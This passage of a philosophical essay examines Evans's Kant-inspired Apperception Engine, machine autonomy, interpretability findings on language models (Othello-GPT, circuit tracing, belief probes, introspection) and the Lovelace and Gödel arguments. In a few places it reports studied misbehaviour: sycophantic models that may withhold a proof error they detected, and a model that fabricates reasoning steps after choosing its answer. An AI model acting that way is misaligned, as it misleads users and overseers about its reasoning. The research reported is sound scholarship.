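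The theory has six starting facts, three about which sensors are on and three about which are neighbours. Each of its two rules has three terms, two conditions and a result, so the total is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. Evans and colleagues compare it with a theory in which a and b each pass through three hidden states, which has a total of 16, and one in which the sensors move between black and white cells, which has a total of 17. The theory with the unseen sensor has the smallest total. When the researchers ran the engine on these readings, it first found a compressed version of the hidden-state theory and later found one with an invented third sensor. They had given it the ability to invent objects, but hadn't specified that this sequence needed one.

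### Scores and limits

The researchers tested the engine on five kinds of task. In one, it had to continue letter sequences such as a, f, b, f, f, c, f, f, f, d, f, f. The next letter is f, because the runs of f get longer. The engine scored a point only if it got every hidden value in a task right.

| Task | Number of tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule | 256 | 97.3% |
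| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3% |
| Letter sequences | 30 | 76.7% |
| Combining light and touch sensors | 20 | 85.0% |
| Tracking objects that pass out of sight | 20 | 90.0% |

Two small neural networks did much worse, as did the simple strategies of always guessing the same value and of guessing that nothing would change. ILASP, a leading logic-based learning program, needed too much memory to attempt the cells, the music or the letters. But the neural networks had only one short sequence to learn from each time, so their failure is weak evidence about a language model trained on trillions of words. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) also qualifies its description of the engine as general-purpose. The code was the same for every task, but the researchers supplied a little extra knowledge for each kind, such as the order of the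 alphabet.

To see whether Kant's conditions helped, the researchers removed them one at a time. The results strongly support one of the two distinctive conditions but give hardly any support to the other. Without the rule that every property must have alternatives, the score on the rows of cells fell from 97.3 to 5.3 per cent, because if "on" doesn't exclude "off", old facts never go away and everything is soon true at once. Without the rule that relations must link all the objects, the score fell only to 95.7 per cent, and the score on music didn't change. Evans and colleagues describe the two remaining conditions as uncontroversial, since other programs of this type use them too.

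The problems were also tiny. Every input was under 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters of ordinary text, and the engine had up to four hours on a desktop computer for each one. The work grows exponentially with the number of variables the rules may use. Four of the seven failures on letter sequences happened because the engine found no theory within its time and memory limits.

A later version works from rougher data. Evans gave it fifty noisy readings from two light sensors, one after another, without showing which belonged to the same moment. Each reading after the first could belong to the same moment as the one before it or to a later one, so there were 2⁴⁹ (more than 500 trillion) ways to group them. A small neural network inside the engine sorted the shades of grey into two classes. The engine found a grouping and a pair of rules, and again invented a third sensor. It also made up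 shades of grey for this sensor, because Kant required every concept to have something particular fall under it.

### Bound by its own rules

In 2022 Evans also used Kant's idea to explain how a machine could have original intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for its source in the history that shaped a system's states, while Evans looks to rules. Pushing a piece of carved wood counts as moving a bishop only because chess has rules, and an event inside a machine could likewise count as a thought because of the rules that govern it. If people supplied those rules, as they did for chess, the aboutness would be derived. Evans proposes a machine that writes its own rules and reprograms itself to follow them, so that the aboutness would be its own. In the ring example, nobody assigned a meaning to c, which stands for a sensor between b and a because of the rules and relations in the theory.

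This explains at most a thought's *de dicto* content, which is what the thought amounts to from the thinker's point of view. It leaves open the thought's *de re* content, which is the thing in the world the thought concerns. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, so *de re* he wanted to marry his mother, though he would never have put it that way. Similarly, if a loose wire actually makes sensors a and b flicker, the engine's rules don't settle whether c is about the wire or about nothing.

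Rules you make for yourself also seem too easy to satisfy. A tennis player who could redraw the lines after every shot would never hit the ball out. If a thought is about the world, the world has to determine whether it is right. Evans therefore adds G. W. F. Hegel's idea of *recollection*, as interpreted by the American philosopher Robert Brandom. A stick standing in water looks bent. When you pull it out and see that it is straight, you conclude that the same stick was straight all along and you were wrong about it. You reinterpret your earlier views as attempts to get at what you now take to be true, knowing that you may have to revise this account again. You are then judging your opinions by the stick itself, not by your latest opinion of it.

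The Apperception Engine doesn't recollect its mistakes. Its theory of the ring predicts that a will be off at the eleventh moment. If a turned out to be on, the engine would have to search from scratch for a theory that covered all eleven moments, and it would have no record of its error. A program that recollected its mistakes would keep the old theory and treat it as a wrong account of the same sensors. Evans acknowledges this limitation, which is awkward because Evans also takes from Kant's essay on enlightenment the idea that a thinker who stopped making new rules would be merely a machine.

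### Whose rules are they?

Evans wrote the standard by which the engine chooses its rules. Lee would therefore call the whole process heteronomous, and Hui would say the same of any machine. Evans has an answer for the unity conditions. They are the least a system must satisfy for there to be a single thinker at all, so they aren't a goal someone imposed on a thinker who already exists.

But a theory can satisfy the unity conditions and still be useless. Evans and colleagues prove that every sequence has a theory that satisfies all of them, and their proof constructs one with a separate hidden state for every moment. Like Blockhead, this theory lists what happened without finding a pattern. The engine avoids such theories by trying small ones first and favoring simpler ones, and Evans admits that Kant gives no guidance about how to choose. Evolution may likewise have given people their preference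 for simple explanations, but people, unlike the engine, can ask whether the simplest explanation is likely to be true.

A 2026 essay in the online magazine Aeon draws on Kant and Hegel to suggest what more a machine would need. It argues that nobody chooses all their priorities from nothing, because without some influence from biology or society we would have no reason to choose anything. But it also argues that someone whose every choice serves one fixed priority, such as survival or pleasure, isn't choosing for themselves. According to the essay, an autonomous person has many projects and principles and revises them when they conflict. For example, a woman who values both honesty and kindness may think differently about honesty after deciding what to tell a dying friend.

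This is a good reply to Lee, because it allows a machine's first goals to come from its makers. It also explains why the engine isn't autonomous, since it has only one objective and can never revise it. The Aeon essay recommends building machines that could revise their motives, which it calls artificial souls, and living with them as equals. Its main reason is that people who hand their choices to systems with no preferences of their own may lose touch with what gives their lives meaning. That is a reason to want such machines, but it doesn't show that anyone can build them.

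Even a machine that wrote its own rules might not recognise their authority. Kant distinguished things that merely behave according to laws, such as planets, from beings that act on their idea of a law. The engine is a little closer to such a being than a planet is, because it stores its rules explicitly and uses them to work out what happens next. But it can't break them. A driver shows that he accepts a speed limit by slowing down when he notices he is over it, and the engine does nothing equivalent.

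A version of the engine that tolerates errors comes closer. Evans and colleagues describe twenty readings that are all p except the third, which is q. The original engine adds three hidden states to explain the exception, at a cost of 10. The tolerant version can use the theory that the reading is always p, which costs 1, plus 1 for the reading that doesn't fit. It would then keep the rule and ignore the exception, much as we ignore a thermometer that briefly shows 90 degrees in a cold room. But the researchers decided how many exceptions to accept in exchange for a simpler rule. The program could recognise a rule's authority only if it could consider reasons for and against the rule, which no version of the engine can do.

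### Self-consciousness and moral feeling

Kim and Schönecker published Evans's paper alongside less hopeful ones in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In one chapter, Tobias Schlicht cites the Kant scholar Henry Allison's 1996 objection to functionalist readings of Kant. Allison said that picturing thinking as elaborate information processing leaves out the fact that thinking is self-conscious. Kant held that I must be able to attach "I think" to any thought of mine. If I couldn't, a rule might operate in me without my ever taking it as my own.

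Evans concedes that the engine has no self-consciousness, and plans to let a later version perceive some of its own operations, so that it has to construct a theory of them as it does for lights and sounds. This might not be enough. A man with amnesia could read a full medical file on the patient in bed 4 without realising that he was that patient. The program's theory of its operations would also have to affect how it operates. For example, a program that noticed it often overlooked divisions by zero should start checking its next division more carefully. We could test for that, and Allison's objection doesn't show that a machine would fail.

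In another chapter of Kim and Schönecker's volume, Schönecker argues from Kant's account of moral feeling that practical reason, which decides what to do, can't be artificial. Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that a person with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead. A machine might similarly work out that a lie was wrong and be unmoved. This argument affects whether a machine could be autonomous in Kant's full sense, but not the claim that the engine makes sense of its readings, because the engine only interprets and never acts.

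One reply draws on Kant, who thought that a being without senses or desires, such as God, would feel no respect for the moral law because nothing in such a being would resist it. So perhaps only creatures that feel temptation need moral feeling. Schönecker could answer that a machine's will, unlike God's, isn't good by nature, so something else would have to move the machine to do what is right. Training might provide that motive, but this would again raise the question of whose standard the machine was following.

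### Does a language model do anything similar?

Training a language model resembles the engine's search in some ways. In both, people choose a standard and an automatic procedure finds something that meets it. No programmer wrote the rule about division by zero into the weights, just as nobody put c into the theory of the ring.

But pretraining doesn't require the network to describe one coherent world. The training text includes work by astronomers and by people who think the Earth is flat, and the loss rewards the network for predicting both. A coherent picture of the world may well help it do this, since most writers describe the same world, but Evans regards successful prediction as only part of making sense of something. Post-training rewards more consistent answers, though it can also make a model sycophantic.

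Any rules a neural network has are also implicit in its weights. Evans considered building the engine that way but decided against it, partly because it is unclear how anyone could then check the unity conditions. Evans and colleagues think the hidden states of the neural networks they discuss only summarize the input, whereas the engine invents things that go beyond it. Because this claim is about what such networks contain, researchers can test it on language models.

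The Aeon essay adds that language models don't go on teaching themselves as people do. AI agents are a partial exception, because they can keep notes. Suppose an agent misses the concealed zero in one proof, learns of its mistake, and saves a note to always check that a divisor isn't zero. If the harness puts this note into later prompts, the agent is following a rule it wrote in response to an error. This is closer to what Evans describes than training is. But a user could have typed the same note, and the agent might follow it only because post-training taught it to follow instructions.

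We could learn more by testing how the agent treats the rule. An agent that has made the rule its own should keep it when a user tells it, without giving a reason, to stop checking. It should also amend the note if it finds that the rule makes it object to good proofs, for instance because the rule doesn't account for an earlier line saying that a and b differ. Even if it did both, its behaviour wouldn't show whether it was applying a general rule or had learned many separate responses to similar proofs. Researchers would have to examine the network itself to find out.

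## What has been found inside language models

Looking inside a language model is worthwhile only if it might contain something besides memorised text. It might, because learning to predict the next token could require learning other things. If a document contains "317 × 46 =", the surest way to predict what comes next is to multiply, and a network that learned to do so would be both multiplying and predicting tokens. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model can't contain anything more than memorised text because it only predicts the next token. That argument also ignores post-training, and it confuses what training rewards with how the network produces the rewarded output.

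None of this shows that any network has learned to multiply, because a program can do well on a test without having the ability being tested. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

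Poor performance can mislead too. Keller and Eisenmann describe a psychological test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A child who understands beliefs will say that the person expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed tests like this one, but when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, its answer did not account for the person being able to see the popcorn. A later study found that many such errors went away when the question explained what a transparent bag lets people see. Errors that looked like rote learning therefore came at least partly from difficulty with transparency rather than with beliefs.

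### Tests for a representation

Grammar provides a simple case for checking what is inside a language model. After "The keys to the cabinet", the right verb is "are", because the subject is "keys". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Language models usually choose "are", and one explanation is that something inside them represents the subject as plural. Millière and Buckner set out three tests of that explanation.

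1. **Can researchers read the information off?** They run the model on many sentences and record its *activations*, the numbers that its units produce along the way. They then train a small program, called a *probe*, to tell singular subjects from plural ones using only the activations, and try it on new sentences.
2. **Does altering the information change the output?** Researchers erase the information about number from the activations and leave the rest alone. If the model was using it, its verbs should stop agreeing with their subjects.
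3. **Do errors match a wrong inner value?** Suppose the model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe reads "plural" at that point, and pushing the activations towards "singular" makes the model write "is", then a wrong inner value caused the mistake.

The second test is necessary because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Similarly, you could estimate how many operations a hospital's surgeons performed from its laundry bills, but the surgeons don't use those bills in their work. The third test requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track, because without one no value would count as wrong.

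Language models do well on the first two tests. Probes can recover grammatical number, and erasing it makes the models worse at agreement. But number is a fact about sentences, so a sceptic can accept that models represent sentences but deny that they represent anything else.

### A network that learned Othello

The best-known evidence that a model trained to predict sequences can learn to represent something beyond them comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds each square.

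Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Each game was a list of squares, such as "C5", with nothing to indicate that there was a board or that C4 is next to C5. The network's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. They then trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, which memorised games can't explain.

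Next, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The simplest kind, *linear* probes, only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add up the results. They were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. The best of the more powerful probes was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network, which suggests that the powerful probes were not simply working out the board for themselves.

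Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes to test whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. The probes were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time. So the network did keep track of the board, but in terms that researchers hadn't expected. Coelho Mollo and Millière's warning that a model's states may not correspond to human words applies even to a game with two colours.

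To test whether the network used this information, both teams changed its activations so that a probe decoded a different board, for example one with a disc flipped. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The table shows the number of errors, counting both legal moves the network missed and illegal moves it included, averaged over 1,000 positions.

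| Alteration | Errors without intervening | Errors after intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc on a board no legal game could reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a single vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a single vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The boards that no legal game could reach are the strongest evidence, because they could not have appeared in the training data. The result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board's layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Millière and Buckner think Othello-GPT has a *world model* in a minimal sense, meaning a set of representations whose relations mirror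 those of a domain and guide what the system does.

### One map or many rules?

Researchers who analyzed Othello-GPT in 2024 found many separate rules, each tied to a few squares. The network apparently has no single, consistent picture of the board, which is what people usually imagine a world model to be. One rule, roughly, is that if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. The rule doesn't cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is often right, because the move probably captured discs along that row, but it can be wrong if the capture ran in another direction. Other rules usually correct these mistakes.

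Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that in the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves before it had finished computing the state of the board. Altering its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions, so it seems to have more than one way of reaching an answer. Othello-GPT falls somewhere between a multiplication table and a child who knows long multiplication, because it can handle games that weren't in its training data but does so with a large collection of rules of thumb.

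A network whose internal workings are a patchwork can still behave coherently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues devised tests of coherence that use only a network's outputs. If two openings lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should allow at least one continuation after one opening that it rules out after the other. Othello-GPT did well when trained on random games and badly when trained on championship games, although earlier tests, including probes, had made the two versions look similar. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes can make an unsound world model look sound.

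The same researchers trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes chose a legal turn almost every time and found the true shortest route between new pairs of places in 97 per cent of cases. Using a probe, the researchers could usually work out where the taxi was from the network's internal activity. But when they replaced 1 per cent of the turns with random detours, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and when they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. A network trained on random routes handled detours far better, though the map the researchers reconstructed from its routes still had impossible streets, including some that passed over others.

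In both cases, the models learned more about the domain from aimless data than from skilful data, presumably because experts and sensible drivers keep to a small part of what is possible. So whether training on a domain produces a coherent model of it depends a good deal on what the data covers.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has discovered gravity. The network predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't been trained on. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples of the force acting on a planet. If it had been using something like Newton's laws, it should have predicted the other forces easily. Instead, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of solar systems. The failure shows that a system can predict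 successfully while falling well short of the best explanation, as Evans's account of making sense of something would lead us to expect. It doesn't show that the network had only memorised its data, since Kepler, too, could predict orbits without Newton's law.

### Planning a rhyme

Networks that handle only Othello moves or orbital coordinates allow clean experiments, but they are very different from chatbots. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, by looking for *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts, and tracing how one feature leads to another.

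Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active inside the model before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It was therefore combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and had not simply learned that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

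The researchers also gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. So although a language model produces one token at a time, it can choose earlier tokens to suit a later one. This is planning on a very small scale, but it is a direct counterexample to the claim that such a model never plans beyond the next word.

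Anthropic says the method reveals only part of what happens between a question and its answer. It is better at showing that a mechanism exists than at ruling out other contributions.

### Looking for beliefs

In the Dallas example the model used a fact, but it doesn't follow that it believed one. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for an inner state to count as a belief, which Millière and Buckner summarise:

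- **Accuracy:** the state tracks the truth.
- **Coherence:** it fits logically with the model's other such states.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested some popular probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. The probes did well on plain statements but worse than chance on their negations, so a probe that had learned to approve "Paris is in France" would tend to approve "Paris is not in France" as well. A probe that detected nothing would have been right about half the time, so these had evidently detected something else, perhaps whether a sentence resembles the simple positive statements on Wikipedia. This is evidence against the probes, but it leaves open whether the models had beliefs.

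Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, focused on use rather than accuracy. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions accompanied by a false claim, such as that according to the BBC the capital of France is New York. They copied the model's activations while it reasoned into a second run of the same model, at a point where the prompt contained a promise to tell the user about something. If the second run then produced text about Paris, they counted Paris as present in the activations. Their score is the share of activations in which the true answer was present minus the share in which the false one was.

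| What came before the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |

A neutral mention, such as "New York is a city", made much less difference than an assertion, so the score doesn't just measure which words have come up. The researchers then strengthened whichever answer the model had not chosen. This moved the odds in the intended direction in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task, where chance would give 50. This is a modest standard of success, since the model may still have given the same answer.

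An activation that makes a model talk about Paris is also much less than the belief that Paris is the capital of France. The experiment is evidence that these states meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, but it doesn't test whether they are logically coherent.

It does suggest investigating the proof case by examining the model's activations. Suppose a sycophantic model agrees with the user that the proof is correct. Its activations might still represent the gap in line six, which would mean the model found the mistake and withheld it, much as Kant's timid adults don't act on what they could work out. Or the user's assertion might have stopped the model from representing the gap. Gemma's scores suggest that an assertion can change a model's inner states as well as its answer.

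### What models report about themselves

Models' explanations of how they reached a verdict can be wrong, so asking the model, though simpler, is unreliable. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition from people's writing, but had developed its own way of adding.

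Better evidence that a model can introspect requires a fact about its inner state that it can't infer from the conversation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the activations for a known concept to a Claude model while it was running and asked it about its own state. Sometimes the model reported an intrusion and correctly named the concept, although the text contained no clue to it. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate rates of detection and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant character it had learned in post-training, so the ability seems to come more from post-training than from pretraining.

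Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues showed each model 30 questions with labels from 1 to 3, which recorded how strongly a particular answer had been present in its activations, without saying what the labels meant. The models then had to label new questions. Gemma was right 39 to 48 per cent of the time and Llama 34 to 54 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. When the researchers injected the false answer into Gemma's activations on the factual questions, the share of questions it labelled "high" for that answer rose from 17 to 47 per cent, even though the wording hadn't changed.

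These results are relevant to Allison's objection that information processing leaves out self-consciousness. At least some models have limited access to their own states. But self-monitoring should also affect what a thinker does next, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say it remains unclear how models use it to update their beliefs. Neither experiment tests whether the model has subjective experience.

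### Does the model reason?

Philosophers disagree about what counts as reasoning. Paul Boghossian's Taking Condition requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion. If your belief that it is raining causes you to believe that the match is off, you haven't inferred anything unless you also regard the rain as a reason to believe it. On this account, a model without beliefs can't reason, however good its proofs are. Critics reply that the condition is too demanding, because it seems to exclude reasoning by animals and unconscious reasoning by people.

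Computational accounts look instead at the kind of procedure. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, while the rule that takes you from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" works whatever P and Q are. Some philosophers count only rules of this kind as inference, and require them to operate on sentence-like representations. Others also accept more flexible procedures, such as those an animal might use with a mental map.

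Keeping track of variables is a good test of whether a network can follow a general procedure. Suppose a program sets a to 7, b to a and c to b, and the network has to give the value of c. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study that trained a network on problems like this. The network first relied on shallow shortcuts, but later developed a mechanism that followed the chain regardless of the names and values. A functionalist would hope to find this sort of change from separate answers to a general method. This network was trained only on such problems, but researchers have found a related mechanism in actual language models, which attach matching internal tags to a person and to that person's attributes.

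Language models also let the subject matter of an argument affect how they judge its logic. The argument "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, but people often accept arguments like it because the conclusion is true. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models, which were also less confident on the problems that took people longer. Another study found that models have a general circuit for such arguments, and that knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override it. If this bias shows that models don't reason, it also shows that people don't. In algebra, the bias suggests that a model should find it harder to spot the error in a bad proof of a true theorem than in a bad proof that 1 equals 2. This prediction would be easy to test.

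Reasoning models write out their steps before answering. This helps them solve problems that need many steps in sequence, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right, and that training on nonsensical steps can even improve performance. Anthropic's researchers observed Claude choosing the answer to a calculation first and then making up steps that led to it. Such steps are poor evidence of why the model gave its answer. A reader commenting on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a forum post about the research, noted that the model writes couplets in a similar way, fixing the ending first and then working out how to get there.

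A good explanation of the gap in line six doesn't show how the program found it. Researchers could change one of the program's written steps, for instance by inserting a statement that a and b differ, and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the program probably didn't use that step to reach its verdict.

### How old are the failures?

Many of the failures that sceptics cite come from models that are now several generations old. Millière and Buckner wrote in 2026 that models capable of advanced mathematics can still stumble on variations of "What is heavier: a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?", but the study they cite dates from 2023. GPT-3.5 failed Ullman's transparent-bag test. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved all of their seating puzzles, but when two descriptions left the same arrangements possible, it often allowed different continuations after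 each. None of these studies shows whether the models of late 2026 have the same weaknesses. Retesting them on the published questions wouldn't settle it, since those questions may now be in the training data.

Evidence that models report unreliably on themselves and give in to false assertions is more recent. But even the 2026 study of beliefs used Llama and Gemma models from earlier years, partly because outside researchers can study the insides of a model only if its weights are available. As a result, the models we understand best internally are usually not the most capable. The most capable systems have since proved new theorems, which they couldn't have done just by recalling stored proofs, but their success doesn't show which of these mechanisms they use.

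### What would change people's minds

For anyone who judges a system by its behaviour, its activations matter only as a guide to what it will do next. Dennett would care that the taxi network fails on detours, because a driver who knew the city could handle them. If a program stopped objecting to division by zero whenever a proof proceeded in an unfamiliar way, he would withdraw the belief he had ascribed to it, whatever the probes showed.

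These experiments are more useful to a functionalist, because they show that networks can have states that work together in the way the theory requires. In the proof case, the decisive experiment would be to find the state that represents that a and b might be equal, and switch it off. The program should then stop objecting to line six and start relying on the later lines. Switching the state on in a sound proof should make the program object by mistake. If there were no such state, and unrelated cues produced the different parts of the reply, a functionalist should conclude that the program hadn't understood the proof.

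These findings would not have changed Searle's mind. He would have said that the man in the room could carry out the interventions by hand, changing some of his numbers and getting different Chinese characters, and still not understand any of the characters. Only evidence that a computer has the brain's relevant causal powers would have persuaded him.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that probes and interventions can show that a state carries information and that the model uses it, but not that training selected the state for tracking the world. To test for such selection, researchers could post-train two copies of a model on questions about which cities lie further north, rewarding one for the true answers and the other for what most people believe. If the same inner state came to track the cities' actual latitudes in one copy and popular opinion in the other, that would be strong evidence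 that the reward determines what the state is about. Bender and Koller would still ask whether the model intended to communicate anything to anyone. Building on the research on planning, researchers could look for an answer by checking whether a state that represents what the user doesn't know shapes the reply.

Lee could accept every result and still object that representing the gap doesn't make the standard of proof the program's own. The more hopeful Kantians need evidence that a program holds to a rule because of the reasons for it. Researchers could look for an inner state that represents *why* dividing by zero fails: multiplying by zero gives the same result for every number, so it can't be undone. If altering that state made the program give up the rule, while altering its memory of what textbooks forbid made no difference, the program would be following the rule because of the reason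 for it rather than because textbooks say so.

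## Whether a machine can originate anything

If a program rejected line six because it grasped why dividing by zero fails, it would be following a reason, but it wouldn't have thought of anything new. The objection that no machine ever could dates to 1843, when Ada Lovelace published notes to her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

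Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine might compose elaborate music if someone could put the rules of harmony into a form it could use, but she argued that the ideas would still belong to whoever supplied the rules. Similarly, when a calculator multiplies two twenty-digit numbers, nobody may have seen the product before, but people supplied the method. Evidence against Lovelace therefore has to be an idea that nobody supplied, not just an unfamiliar result.

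### Turing's replies

Besides making the comparison with an atomic pile, Turing answered Lovelace by saying that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought that people who find this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Mathematics has many counterexamples. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, follows from axioms that fit on a page, yet mathematicians looked for a proof for 167 years.

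Surprise is poor evidence of originality, since even a leaking roof can surprise its owner. Turing's proposal for a machine that learns was a better answer. He suggested building something like a child's mind and educating it with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it, so its later behaviour wouldn't be confined to what its maker foresaw. Turing also doubted that people meet a stricter standard, because a person's original work may have grown out of what they were taught. He quoted the physicist Douglas Hartree, who wrote in 1949 that Lovelace's remark didn't rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself".

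Language models have proved Turing right that makers can't always foresee what their machines will do, since nobody who trained one decided what it would say about line six. But a maker can supply an idea without foreseeing how the machine will use it. Similarly, a teacher who gives a pupil the run of a library doesn't know which book he will quote, even though the quotation will come from the library.

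In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to everyone. A child who notices, with no help, that adding consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 always gives a square number has had an idea of her own, though the ancient Greeks had it first. We can often tell that a child worked something out because we know roughly what she has read. A language model has been trained on so much text that we usually can't tell whether it worked an idea out or recalled it. The clearest evidence that a model can originate something is therefore a result that nobody had before.

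### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned Lovelace's remark into a test. They complained that Turing's game rewards programmers for tricking the judge. A program passes their Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output isn't a fluke caused by faulty hardware, but comes from processes that the program can repeat.
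3. The designers, or anyone with their knowledge and resources, can't explain how the program produced the output by appealing to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had themselves built a program called BRUTUS, which wrote short stories about betrayal. A reader might have found the stories inventive, but BRUTUS fails because its designers could say where the plots and phrases came from. This result is sensible for hand-written programs, since designers who can trace everything in a story to something they put in are its authors.

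The test is far too easy for a trained network to pass, because nobody can fully explain why the network produced one sentence and not another. Almost any output passes, and GPT-3.5's wrong answers about the transparent bag of popcorn would have passed when it gave them. The test also makes originality depend on what other people know. Anthropic's researchers have partly traced how Claude planned a couplet around the word "rabbit". If they explained the rest, the same couplet would no longer be original under the test. Yet nobody would call Bach's music unoriginal if neuroscientists worked out how he composed it.

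If the third condition were tightened to require that the designers couldn't explain the output even with unlimited time, no program would pass, because the designers could in principle recompute every step. That would exclude machines by definition, as Lucas did.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas had a separate argument that a person can reach truths that a machine can't. The physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It concerns *formal systems*, which consist of fixed axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, so that a computer could apply the rules mechanically. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its denial. The argument goes as follows:

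1. Take any consistent formal system, F, that includes basic arithmetic.
2. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F can't prove it.
3. F can't prove G. If it did, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is false, which would make it inconsistent.
4. So G is true, and anyone who follows this reasoning can see that it is.
5. We can therefore see a truth that F can't prove, so our minds don't work by F.
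6. The same goes for every other consistent system, so our minds aren't machines.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer could imitate, and went looking for it in quantum physics.

Nobody disputes Gödel's theorem, but step 4 is too strong. The reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*. F can prove that conditional too, so the person has no advantage over the machine here. Putnam made this objection in 1960. To gain an advantage, the person would have to know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a small system of arithmetic, but F is supposed to include everything a mathematician could ever prove, and nobody can survey a system like that. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege had already published most of his system of logic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out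 a contradiction in it.

Lucas answered that we must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, and people don't believe everything. But people hold contradictory beliefs all the time without drawing every conclusion from them, and a machine could do the same.

Turing had discussed a similar argument in 1950. He replied that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine gets stuck. He added that a person who outdoes one machine hasn't outdone all of them at once, since a cleverer machine may be able to answer the question. C. H. Whiteley turned the argument on Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can assert it consistently, but this doesn't show that Lucas's mind works differently from theirs.

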